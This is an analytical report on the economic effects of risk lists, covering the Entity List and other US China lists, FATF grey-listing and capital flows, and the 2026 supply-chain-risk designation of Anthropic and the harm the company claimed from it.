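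The most informative case is WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other companies, many of them American. On June 9 its shares fell 3.7% in Hong Kong, while the Hang Seng index fell 0.4%. Its Shanghai shares fell 2.6%. Of these companies, WuXi was the one that faced a specific law, because the Biosecure provisions refer to the 1260H list. BYD, which sells hardly any cars to American drivers, rose. This is the pattern the expected-law channel predicts, although the evidence covers only a few companies on one day. Alibaba's 1% fall is well within a technology share's normal daily movement.

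A listing can also affect a company that is not on the list if customers confuse it with one that is. The June update names TP-Link's Chinese company, which sells routers mainly in China, but not TP-Link Systems, the separate California company that American officials have been investigating. TP-Link Systems said the listing does not apply to it.

### American suppliers lose money too

Researchers have studied the Entity List more closely, though mostly by looking at the American suppliers of the parties on it. Many of those parties are institutes, universities or private companies, while the suppliers are often large companies with shares on American exchanges.

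Crosignani and colleagues collected the dates on which Chinese entities were announced as additions to the Entity List and two related Commerce Department lists, then matched those entities to a database of supply contracts. They found 250 events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 American suppliers. They estimated each share's normal behaviour from trading days 150 to 50 before the announcement and measured abnormal returns from 10 days before to 20 days after. In the 10 days before, the cumulative abnormal return was −0.6%, not statistically different from zero. By the second day after the announcement it was −2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of −3.8% to −1.5%. The loss remained 20 days after the announcement. Their headline estimate is a fall of 2.5%, or $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156.

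Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, reached a similar estimate with a slightly different method. They dated each listing by its first press report, which came 1 to 13 days before the restrictions took effect, and found that American suppliers lost 2.7% over 11 days. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both teams used the same supply database and many of the same listings.

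Both studies also rely heavily on May 2019, when the Commerce Department listed Huawei, a telecoms company with many American suppliers, and the United States raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods. Liu and colleagues adjust their significance tests for so many shares moving together, which makes the estimates less certain but cannot remove the effect of the tariffs. Crosignani and colleagues argue that tariffs are an unlikely explanation because they hit whole industries, while the study compares similar exporters in the same industry. This is a good defence of their results on company accounts, but the share-price estimates have no such comparison group. Those estimates come from a model that adjusts for a company's size and a few other traits, but not for how much it sells to China.

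Even if the 2.5% is exactly right, most of it is probably not an announcement effect as this report defines the term. Suppose a supplier earns 5% of its profits from a Chinese company, and investors are sure that Commerce will refuse a licence. The shares should fall by 5% on the day of the announcement and not at all on the day the rule begins to bind. That fall reflects the cost of the rule, even though it happens before the rule binds. An early drop in a share price shows when investors found out about a restriction, but not whether the price would have fallen if the company had been listed without one.

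Affected suppliers cut back their business with Chinese customers more than the law required. Crosignani and colleagues compared these suppliers with other American companies that exported to China. They found that the suppliers' terminations of relations with Chinese customers that were not on any of the lists rose by 50% to 75%, and the number of new Chinese customers fell by 60% to 68%.

The researchers offer two explanations. Suppliers may have feared that an unlisted customer would illegally resell their goods to a listed one, or they may have taken the listing as a warning that more controls were coming. Both explanations belong mainly to the expected-law channel, but the result is de-risking, in which a harmless Chinese customer loses its supplier because another firm was listed.

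The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Over the following three years their total number of customers fell, their number of American customers did not change, and they gained no significant share of customers in Europe or allied Asian countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 7.1% relative to similar exporters. Banks lent them less in term loans, at higher rates and for shorter periods, but did not change their credit lines. Investment did not fall significantly after adjusting for company size, possibly because losing one customer doesn't change what a company expects to earn over decades.

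The comparisons that use company accounts have a weakness: their selection of affected suppliers tilts the sample towards those that visibly suffered. Where a Chinese customer was listed several times, the researchers kept the supplier only if the first listing was also the one that hurt its share price most. This removed 16 of 145 cases. The results are similar but noisier with those cases included.

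### Who gains, and what happens to the listed companies

Liu and colleagues found that shares in the Chinese suppliers of listed companies made an average abnormal gain of 3.48% over the 11 days around the announcement. If a listing revealed something bad about the listed company, such as weak finances, its Chinese suppliers should have lost value along with its American ones. They presumably gained because investors expected them to receive the orders that American suppliers could no longer fill. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies did replace American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenues also rose at foreign companies outside the United States that already sold to them.

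The evidence on companies placed on the Entity List is harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues found that, among companies traded on mainland Chinese exchanges, those on the list spent more on research afterwards and filed more patents, while their return on assets did not change. Their paper is an early draft and is inconsistent about whether the suppliers' patents rose or fell.

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found far more damage. From 1,227 Chinese names on the Entity List, they studied 149 public and private companies that had enough financial data, and compared them with similar companies that had not been listed by the same date. Revenue fell by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33% on average over the five years after listing. They found no significant effect on profit or on two standard measures of ability to pay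 debts.

The null result on solvency is weak evidence about survival, because the sample includes only companies that reported at least three years of data after their listing, which excludes any that went bankrupt quickly. The revenue figure may overstate the loss, because companies can move business to new affiliates that are not on the list, and the researchers could not observe this.

The large fall in revenue is odd because the Entity List restricts what a company can buy but does not stop anyone from buying from it. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the products may have got worse without American parts, that the company may not have been able to make enough to fill its orders, or that customers may have taken the listing as a sign of risk and gone elsewhere. Only the last would be an announcement effect, and possibly stigma, but the data do not show how much of the fall it explains.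 Removals from the list might have helped to measure it, but they are rare, and the study keeps counting the few removed companies as listed.

### Chinese AI companies

In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They included SenseTime and Megvii, two AI companies best known for facial recognition. Neither had publicly traded shares, so there is no abnormal return to measure. Megvii had applied that August to sell shares in Hong Kong, but the application lapsed in February 2020. It later tried Shanghai and gave up in 2024. Megvii's heavy losses would have made selling shares difficult even without the restrictions.

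SenseTime came closer to a clean test. On December 10, 2021, the day it was due to price its Hong Kong share sale, the US Treasury put it on the investment blacklist. SenseTime postponed the sale, which was only days away, even though the ban on buying its shares would not take effect for another 60 days. Ten days later it tried again with the same number of shares and the same price range, but without American buyers. Large investors, several of them backed by the Chinese state, committed more money than they had before. The shares sold at the bottom of the range and rose about 7% on their first day of trading, December 30. The blacklisting delayed the sale by about two weeks and lost SenseTime its American investors, but other buyers took up the shares at a price it had been prepared to accept before the ban.

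In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, a maker of large language models that grew out of Tsinghua University, to the Entity List, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. In March, state-backed investors from three Chinese cities invested a total of 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) in the company.

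Zhipu might well have received the support without the listing. It already had state investors, and after DeepSeek's success that January, Chinese cities were competing to fund AI companies. The listing may still have helped. Albertson and colleagues cite a study by Hu and colleagues (2025) which found that listings made Chinese government subsidies work better, partly by making it easier for the companies to raise other finance.

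The US also added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, to its Entity List in March 2025, and the academy demanded that Washington reverse the decision. The academy has no shares or profits, so any damage would have to appear in its research, for instance in fewer American co-authors or less access to computing power.

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, after a sale that raised about $560 million, and rose 13% on the first day. MiniMax, a rival Chinese developer that, unlike Zhipu, was not on the Entity List, started trading a day later and doubled. The gap could reflect a penalty for being listed, but the two companies also had different products and customers, and MiniMax earned much more of its revenue abroad. By mid-February Zhipu's shares had risen 320% and it was planning a second flotation in Shanghai. Unlike the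 Treasury's blacklist, the Entity List does not stop anyone from buying a company's shares. Investors in Zhipu mostly had to judge whether it could build good models without American chips, and by February they evidently thought it could.

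## The FATF grey list: capital flows without sanctions

Unlike the Entity List, which legally restricts what exporters can sell, the FATF's grey list imposes no sanctions, so a country on it can still borrow, trade and receive money from abroad. Any fall in capital inflows after a listing must therefore have another cause. Finance ministries fear the list, and some proposals for an international AI body are modelled on the FATF, but economists disagree about whether a listing changes capital flows.

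### From on-site visit to removal

The FATF sets 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. About once a decade, experts from other countries check whether each one does. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the steps. A team of about five specialists in law, finance and policing spends about ten working days in the country and then drafts a report. At least 27 weeks after the visit, the FATF's members discuss the report at a plenary meeting and settle the final wording.

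The report grades both the country's laws and how well they work in practice. *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021) describes the rules for what happened next. A country was referred for closer review if, for example, it fell short on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations, or if its measures had little effect on at least 6 of 11 goals. It then had a year to improve before the FATF could list it. So at least a year and a half passed between the visit and a listing, and the report was public for much of that time.

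If the country does not improve enough, the FATF draws up an action plan with its government and asks for a high-level political commitment to carry it out. The country then goes on the grey list, which the FATF updates every February, June and October. To get off the list, the government must complete all or nearly all of the plan. Inspectors visit again to confirm that the reforms are under way, and the next plenary can remove the country.

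The grey list had 22 jurisdictions on June 19, 2026, according to the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). On October 30 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Monaco had been on the list for 28 months. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on a separate black list. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to require extra checks on business with Myanmar.

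### Why banks react to a list without sanctions

The FATF does not ask banks to make extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and has said so explicitly since October 2019. But it encourages its members to consider the listing when they analyse risk, and national supervisors pass this advice on. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to include the listed countries' risks in their assessments, while acknowledging that the FATF does not call for extra checks. The US Treasury's financial-crime bureau tells American institutions to consider the FATF's position when they review their policies. A bank that ignores this advice and is later found to have handled dirty money will have trouble defending itself.

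According to Lagarda and Verastegui, a bank's software sorts countries into risk classes, which staff typically update only when the FATF publishes its official statement. After an update, a payment that used to pass automatically may have to wait for an employee to check it, which takes longer and costs more. This matters most in correspondent banking, where a large bank holds accounts for smaller foreign banks and makes payments for them in dollars or euros. Most banks in poorer countries can't make payments abroad without such an account.

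Suppose a New York bank earns $80,000 a year from one of these accounts and spends $50,000 a year checking the payments. If a grey-listing raises the cost of the checks to $100,000, the account loses money and the bank closes it, even if the foreign bank has done nothing wrong. Closing accounts for this reason is called de-risking. When the country comes off the list, the checks cost $50,000 again, but taking the customer back requires a new investigation that costs, say, $90,000. The New York bank would need three years of $30,000 profits to recover that, so it may not reopen the account.

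The political scientist Julia Morse calls this kind of pressure "market enforcement". In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that when an international body is a credible judge and countries compete for capital, investors use its ratings to assess risk and to form more stable expectations of the market. This combines the information and coordination channels. Banks' compliance departments seem to respond more through the expected-law channel, because the FATF's report has usually been public for a year or more by the time the list is published, and the listing mainly changes how a supervisor will judge the bank.

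Part of the effect also comes from ordinary law. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, and European banks must make extra checks on business with them. Morris and colleagues note that the EU adds countries from the grey list, with some exemptions, including for its own members. A Frankfurt bank that tightens its checks right after a grey-listing may be preparing for a legal duty that will start a few months later. Malta, Croatia and Bulgaria have been on the grey list but were exempt from the EU list because they are members. Comparing them with similar countries outside the EU could separate the legal effect from the effect of the grey-listing itself, but three countries are too few to show much.

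### Evidence that inflows fall

Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) counted customers' cross-border payments each month from 2004 to 2014 on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. After a country joined the grey list, it received 7 to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world, but the number it sent did not change consistently. Extra checks at the sender's bank, or foreign customers' decisions not to send money, are therefore more likely causes than the closure of correspondent accounts, which should have reduced payments in both directions. Morris and colleagues add that the falls were not concentrated in the countries that people usually blame for de-risking.

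The most quoted estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), two economists at the International Monetary Fund. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* covers 89 countries, nearly all emerging or developing, from 2000 to 2017. To control for other influences on capital flows, they used lasso, a statistical procedure that picks the most useful variables from a long list. They found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after gray-listing. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0%, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other investment, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. These parts add up to 9.5% because each comes from a separate regression, and the mismatch gives some idea of how imprecise the estimates are.

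The 7.6% is a share of quarterly GDP, not annual GDP, because Kida and Paetzold divide each quarter's inflow by that quarter's GDP. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion produces about $25 billion a quarter, and 7.6% of that is $1.9 billion, or 1.9% of annual GDP. The loss would reach 7.6% of annual GDP only if the shortfall lasted the whole year, and Kida and Paetzold's charts show a sharp fall followed by a quick rebound. Morris and colleagues describe the same result as a 7.6% decline in inflows, which is a different quantity.

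Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. They used balance-of-payments records, currency trading data and the payment messages that banks send each other. They first compared each country's flows in the quarters around a listing with their usual level, after allowing for other influences, and found that banking and capital inflows were lower by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They then used a regression discontinuity in time and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at publication.

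| Estimate | Share of quarterly GDP | Amount per quarter if annual GDP is $100 billion | Share of annual GDP if it lasts one quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kida and Paetzold, average fall in inflows | 7.6% | $1.9 billion | 1.9% |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, average fall around listing | 1.3–2.6% | $325–650 million | 0.3–0.65% |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, drop at publication | 1.2–1.4% | $300–350 million | 0.3–0.35% |

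Lagarda and Verastegui calculate that a listing costs a total of about 1.1% of annual GDP, counting both the fall in capital inflows and the rise in outflows. The figure covers roughly one quarter of disruption, so a longer disruption would cost more.

They also checked whether something else about the publication dates could explain the gap. They randomly moved each country's listing to other quarters in which the FATF had published a statement, and repeated this 500 times. The random dates produced gaps close to zero, and the real gap was far outside their range. As one would expect, the effect was larger in emerging and developing countries, where banking inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP, than in advanced ones, where they fell by 0.9%.

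The two studies disagree about capital outflows. Kida and Paetzold found that outflows surged a few quarters before the listing and then fell by about 3% of GDP when the country was listed, while Lagarda and Verastegui found that outflows rose by 1 to 2%. We can conclude little about outflows from this evidence.

### Evidence that little happens

Kudrle (2009) looked at bank deposits and loans in 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found no substantial or consistent effect. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) used annual data on 126 countries and found no effect on the growth of total bank claims, although banks in listed countries moved more money abroad. They concluded that they could "completely exclude" a stigma effect. That conclusion is too strong, because an estimate that is not statistically significant may reflect a real effect too small for the data to detect.

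The most direct challenge is a replication of Morse, who found that banks' liabilities to foreigners, such as deposits and debt, fell by about 15% in listed countries between 2010 and 2015. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, noticed that her data covered 47 listed countries but her main regression used only 10, because the statistical software had dropped every observation that lacked a value for any control variable. The missing values were not random and tended to remove listed countries with large foreign liabilities.

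Case-Ruchala and Nance first removed the control variables but kept the same 10 listed countries. The effect hardly changed, so the controls had not produced it. When they ran the same simple regression on all 47 listed countries, the estimated fall shrank to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant effect on foreigners' holdings of shares and bonds, and later found none on direct investment or World Bank aid.

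Their interviews with bankers suggest why. A head of compliance named several of the many lists a bank might use, including those of the US Treasury, the EU, the Bank of England and the United Nations. Specialist companies now also sell banks detailed profiles of individual customers, which makes a warning about a whole country look crude. Two interviewees said banks need to show regulators that their software includes the FATF list, but Case-Ruchala and Nance suspect this is mostly a formality.

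Morris and colleagues at La Trobe University compared 173 countries from 2000 to 2019. Between 2008 and 2015, grey-listing was mostly correlated with worse outcomes, including slower growth and more bad loans. From 2016, it was correlated with some better outcomes, including higher share values and fewer bad loans. They suggest that the FATF's language had become more encouraging and that investors had learned to expect listed countries to be removed later.

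This evidence is weaker than it sounds, in both directions. The paper labels some results "weakly significant" at a 60% confidence level. At that level, about 40% of the many indicators tested would qualify even if listings had no effect. The paper describes its findings as correlations rather than effects.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that some studies use annual data. If a listing cuts inflows by 2% of quarterly GDP for two quarters, the loss is 1% of annual GDP. Inflows to a developing country can easily change by several percent of GDP from one year to the next, so an annual study would need a great many listings to detect the effect.

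The studies also measure different things. Banks' foreign liabilities are a stock, whereas inflows are additions to it. If a country's banks owe foreigners 20% of annual GDP, an inflow shortfall of 2% of quarterly GDP, or 0.5% of annual GDP, reduces that stock by only 2.5%. The margin of error in Case-Ruchala and Nance's full-sample estimate runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%. Their result therefore rules out Morse's 15% but is compatible with Lagarda and Verastegui's fall, at least if it lasts only a few quarters. Their estimate for shares and bonds is even less informative, with a margin of error from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 17%.

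Estimates of the effect of listing depend heavily on the choice of control variables. More than 20 countries joined the list in February 2010, during the recovery from the global financial crisis. One was Greece, which is in Kida and Paetzold's sample and needed an international bailout that May. Foreign money would have left Greece even if the FATF had not listed it. Kida and Paetzold control for global economic conditions with variables such as US interest rates, but do not compare countries within the same quarter. This may partly explain why their estimate is about three times as large as Lagarda and Verastegui's.

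Lagarda and Verastegui's results depend on controls too. With only country and quarter fixed effects, the fall in banking inflows is not statistically significant. It becomes larger and clearer when they add US interest rates. This is odd, because US interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the quarter fixed effects should already have absorbed them. Perhaps the set of countries changed as they added variables with missing values, the problem Case-Ruchala and Nance found in Morse's work. Lagarda and Verastegui's table of listings also omits some countries, including Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates. If the analysis treats these countries as never listed, it will understate the effect.

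Another difficulty is that people can anticipate a listing. Bankers can read the FATF's report long before it, and the early surge in outflows that Kida and Paetzold found suggests that people inside the country act on what they expect. When Lagarda and Verastegui measured from the first public announcement instead of the formal listing, their estimate of the fall in banking inflows rose from 1.25% to 1.55% of quarterly GDP.

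Lagarda and Verastegui interpret the remaining drop as occurring when banks' software changes a country's risk class, but quarterly data can't establish that. Their method counts the entire listing quarter as after publication, yet the June 2024 plenary ended on June 28, two days before the quarter did. For countries listed in June, much of the measured drop must have happened before the list came out. Monthly or daily payment records would test this interpretation much better. Collin and colleagues' monthly payment counts come closest, and they show a fall.

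Finally, a family that can no longer send money through a bank may use a money-transfer shop, an informal dealer or a cryptocurrency instead, and data on bank flows will show only the loss. Kida and Paetzold looked for such shifts in "net errors and omissions", the item statisticians use to balance a country's international accounts, which partly reflects unrecorded flows. It rose slightly after listings, but by much less than inflows fell. That is somewhat reassuring, though their data end in 2017 and dollar-linked cryptocurrencies have become much easier to use since then.

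A listing probably reduces capital inflows to developing countries by roughly 1 to 2.5% of GDP in the quarters around it. The 7.6% figure is probably too high. The evidence that banks' compliance rules cause the fall is weaker than the evidence for the fall itself.

### Only part of the money returns

Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that when a country leaves the list, inflows recover by 40 to 70% of the original drop. Banking inflows rise by about 0.76% of quarterly GDP at removal, after falling by 1.25% at listing. They also found that the number of foreign banks sending payments to a listed country shrank and only partly recovered around the time of removal. The cost of reopening correspondent accounts or stigma could explain why inflows don't fully recover, but these data can't separate the two.

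But the estimate may be too low. Removals are easier to predict than listings, because the FATF announces before the final inspection that a country has largely finished its plan. NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reported two weeks before Monaco's removal that the FATF had found the country's plan substantially complete. The jump on removal day excludes banks and investors who return early or two years later.

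### Do listed governments reform?

Governments do seem to respond, even if the financial penalty is smaller than they think. Morse found that listed countries made financing terrorism a crime sooner than other countries did, and that the difference was greater for countries whose banks were more closely tied to foreign markets. Case-Ruchala and Nance note that their replication does not overturn this result. One of them had earlier interviewed a German finance ministry official who insisted that the lists worked by creating fear of financial harm and, when asked for an example, replied, "It's simply believed."

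Governments can change their laws because they believe a listing has caused or will cause losses, even without an actual penalty. Morris and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Jason Sharman on the FATF's first lists, from the early 2000s. St Kitts and Nevis, Vanuatu and the Cook Islands changed their rules after suffering losses that they blamed on the listing, while Austria, the Cayman Islands, the Isle of Man and Mauritius did so because they expected losses. Many of these governments might have reformed anyway, so the comparison with unlisted countries in Morse's study is stronger evidence than the individual cases.

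*Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*, from the London security think tank RUSI, credits the FATF's pressure with new laws, new agencies and better responses to financial crime. It also reports the complaint that governments use such lists as weapons against countries with little say in making them. However, the FATF has also listed allies of its own members. According to Lawfare, Morse counted at least eighteen official US allies on the grey list.

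Countries can pass laws more easily than they can enforce them, and Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2025) argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while their economies bear the costs. Repeated listings fit this argument. In Lagarda and Verastegui's table, about 30 of 86 countries have been listed more than once, and Panama, the Philippines, Nigeria and Myanmar three times each. But the FATF also made its test harder in 2013, when it began to grade effectiveness as well as laws, so a country could fail a second time even if its controls had not weakened.

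New laws did not keep South Africa off the grey list. A team visited in October and November 2019, and the FATF published its critical report in October 2021. In December 2022, with a listing likely, South Africa enacted two laws that closed many of the gaps in its rules. The FATF listed the country on February 24, 2023. Most of the 22 items in the action plan concerned enforcement, such as investigating and prosecuting more cases of serious money laundering and terrorist financing. South Africa completed them in June 2025. Inspectors returned in July 2025, and the FATF removed the country on October 24, 2025, 32 months after listing it.

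The South African Treasury had predicted a limited economic impact because no item in the plan directly concerned its banks' precautions against money laundering. But foreign banks had reason to be more careful, because the EU added South Africa to its own binding list in July 2023. Nobody can isolate the listing's economic effect in the country's accounts, because South Africa also had record power cuts in 2023, and in May the US ambassador accused it of supplying arms to Russia, an accusation that sent the rand to a record low.

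None of these studies measures whether there is less money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui can't separate legal from illegal transactions, but they argue that a fall this large must include a good deal of legitimate business. The listing clearly harms some people who have done nothing wrong. The evidence for its benefit, better enforcement, consists mostly of laws passed and plans completed.

### New criteria for the poorest countries

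In October 2024 the FATF changed which countries it reviews for listing. It now gives priority to its own members, countries the World Bank classes as high-income, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets (previously $5 billion), according to FATF (2024). High-income countries with two banks or fewer are exempt. The FATF will not prioritise countries the United Nations classes as least developed unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and it may give them two years to improve instead of one. It expects the change to halve the number of listings among countries with little capacity to comply. Bloomberg's *dirty money watchdog signals greater scrutiny of wealthy nations* (2024) reported that Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then the FATF's new president, wanted to hold the most developed countries particularly accountable.

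Listings reduce capital inflows most in emerging and developing countries, which supports the change. Seven of the 22 countries on the list in June 2026 were least developed countries: Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. Kenya, Cameroon and Vietnam are not in that category, so the main exemption would not have helped them. The new criteria apply to the round of evaluations that began in late 2025 and will last almost six years, so they have affected few countries so far.

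The change also makes the list less informative. Under the new criteria, two countries with equally weak controls can get different treatment because one has a larger financial sector or a higher income. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the international financial system, where large financial centres matter more. But a bank that uses the grey list to sort countries into safe and risky will more often class a poor country with weak controls as safe.

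## Stigma: the supply-chain-risk label on Anthropic

When a country leaves the FATF's grey list, only part of the money it lost returns. Some of the remaining gap may be *stigma*, the part of a penalty that exceeds what the listing's information justifies or that outlasts the listing. Suppose a company on a risk list loses $10 million in sales. It loses $4 million because the listing made those sales illegal, $2 million because customers reasonably expected more restrictions, $1 million because customers learned something true and damaging about the company, and $1 million because customers saw others leaving. The remaining $2 million is stigma.

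Nobody can observe these parts separately, so researchers need indirect tests. They can compare the listed company with an unlisted company about which the same facts are true, and see whether the listed one loses more than the facts and the law can explain. They can also see whether the penalty lasts after a correction, such as a court ruling that the listing was wrong. Both tests can mislead. For example, a customer that has signed a two-year contract with a rival will stay away until it ends, even if the listing is corrected and the customer thinks no worse of the company.

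### Banks named in 1932 and 1933

From February 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a US government agency, lent to banks confidentially. On August 22 the Clerk of the House of Representatives decided to publish partial lists of the borrowers, which newspapers printed. The other borrowers were not identified. Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more money from the banks on the lists than from banks left off them.

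Anbil calls this stigma, using the word more broadly than this section does. Depositors learned that their bank had needed emergency help. Because there was no federal deposit insurance in 1932, even a depositor who thought the bank was sound had reason to withdraw if others might. In the 2017 working paper version, the penalty faded for the banks named first once later lists named others. Nothing about the first banks had changed, so part of their penalty must have come from standing out. Perhaps depositors also concluded that borrowing was common and therefore less alarming. The published article's abstract no longer mentions this result, so it may be less secure.

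The leak also changed who borrowed. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019), in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, found that afterwards only weaker banks, with less ready cash, kept using the agency whose borrowers had been named. Stronger banks went to a lender that still kept names secret. Being on the list therefore became a better sign of weakness after the leak, much as a harsh credit rating can become accurate through its own effects.

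The bank holiday of March 1933 comes closer to passing both tests. The government closed every bank in the country and let them reopen in stages. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023) found in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* that deposits grew faster at the banks that reopened first than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. The gap lasted a decade, although permission to reopen was itself a kind of correction. The money moved to other banks and towns, but this had no measurable effect on how quickly places recovered from the Depression.

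### Two posts and two laws

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, received a supply-chain-risk label in 2026, and the label's announcement can be dated separately from its legal effect. The US military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling supplies essential to national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26.

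In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label on X a little over an hour later. The formal letters, dated March 3, reached Anthropic on March 4 and rested on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national-security computer systems. The other, from 2018, lets federal agencies keep risky information technology out of their contracts. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

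| 2026 | Event | Legal position afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth post | Agencies under orders to stop using Claude; no formal designation |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives the letters | Pentagon bars Anthropic under both laws |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington | No change |
| March 26 | San Francisco judge grants an injunction | Both posts and the 2010-law label suspended; the 2018-law label remains |
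| April 8 | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the 2018-law label | No change |
| August 27 | San Francisco judge rules for Anthropic | 2010-law label struck down |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 | 2018-law label upheld |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | Request still pending in late November |

Only five days passed between the posts and the letters, too few to measure much. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so an event study is impossible. But the posts covered far more customers than the laws did. Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that no statute gave him that power, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

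| Customer | Covered by the two laws? | Covered by the February 27 posts? | Likeliest reason to drop Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon office | Yes | Yes | Obeying the law |
| Contractor using Claude in its work for the Pentagon | Yes | Yes | Obeying the law |
| Civilian agency, such as the Treasury | No | Yes | Obeying the president |
| The same contractor using Claude for its payroll | No | Yes | Fear of losing Pentagon contracts |
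| Company with no military business | No | No | Information, other customers' reactions or stigma |

A contractor that dropped Claude from its payroll department may have been acting rationally. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the San Francisco ruling, pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's ban without a statute by quietly declining to give new contracts to companies that ignored it. Several law firms advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. These reactions belong to the expected-law channel.

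The label's history gave customers another reason to worry. Congress wrote the 2010 law to guard against sabotage by hostile powers, and the government had never publicly applied such a label to an American company. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* compared the designation to the treatment of China's Huawei. A customer who knew the label only from such cases could easily have assumed that Claude contained a hidden means of spying.

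### The harm Anthropic claimed

The evidence of harm comes mainly from sworn statements by Anthropic's executives, which the company filed with its lawsuit on March 9 and Reuters listed in a report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, said more than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company had cut a planned $10 million contract to $5 million because of the dispute. Two financial companies had refused to sign deals together worth about $80 million unless they could cancel at any time. In all, about $180 million in deals under negotiation with financial institutions had run into trouble. A partner serving the Food and Drug Administration had also switched to a rival model, costing Anthropic an expected $100 million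 or more in future sales.

The customers who demanded cancellation rights still wanted Claude, but they wanted to be able to cancel if using it became illegal or awkward. One would expect this if they feared future restrictions. A customer who had come to believe that Claude was sabotaged would presumably not have wanted it on any terms.

The financial technology company looks more like a case of stigma, since it blamed the "situation" and is an unlikely military supplier. But it may have worried that its clients included defence contractors, or that the dispute would damage Anthropic's ability to keep its service running. Choosing between these explanations would require much more information about the company.

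Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, made the largest claim, that the government's actions could cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", after allowing for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading" of them. The individual losses that the executives listed total only about $450 million, even if none overlap. This counts the $180 million in talks, the $100 million in expected sales, the two smaller contracts and about $150 million a year in Pentagon business. Lost government spending could not make up the difference, because Anthropic expected just over half a billion dollars a year from the whole public sector. Even if "multiple billions" means only two, private companies would have had to account for about three-quarters of the loss.

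So the forecast depended mostly on how private customers would interpret Hegseth's post, and the executives had only ten days of evidence about that. The numbers also come from a litigant that had to convince a judge it was suffering irreparable harm. Four days before the lawsuit, when Anthropic needed to reassure its customers, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Both could be true, because customers outside the label's legal scope may still have been frightened. But Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the narrow legal scope to its customers and the fear to the court.

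The government had the opposite incentive, and its lawyers argued that Anthropic had suffered no actual stigma. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label issued under the 2018 law, describing the risk as "relatively contained" financial harm to one company. Trade associations that supported Anthropic told the San Francisco court that their members had terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and reworked products for the government. The associations were not claiming damages themselves, but they represent technology companies with an interest in limiting the Pentagon's power over suppliers.

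### Why growth does not settle it

Anthropic's revenue rose quickly after the announcement. The company reported annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $14 billion in mid-February and more than $30 billion in early April. It also said the number of business customers spending over $1 million a year had grown from 500 to more than 1,000.

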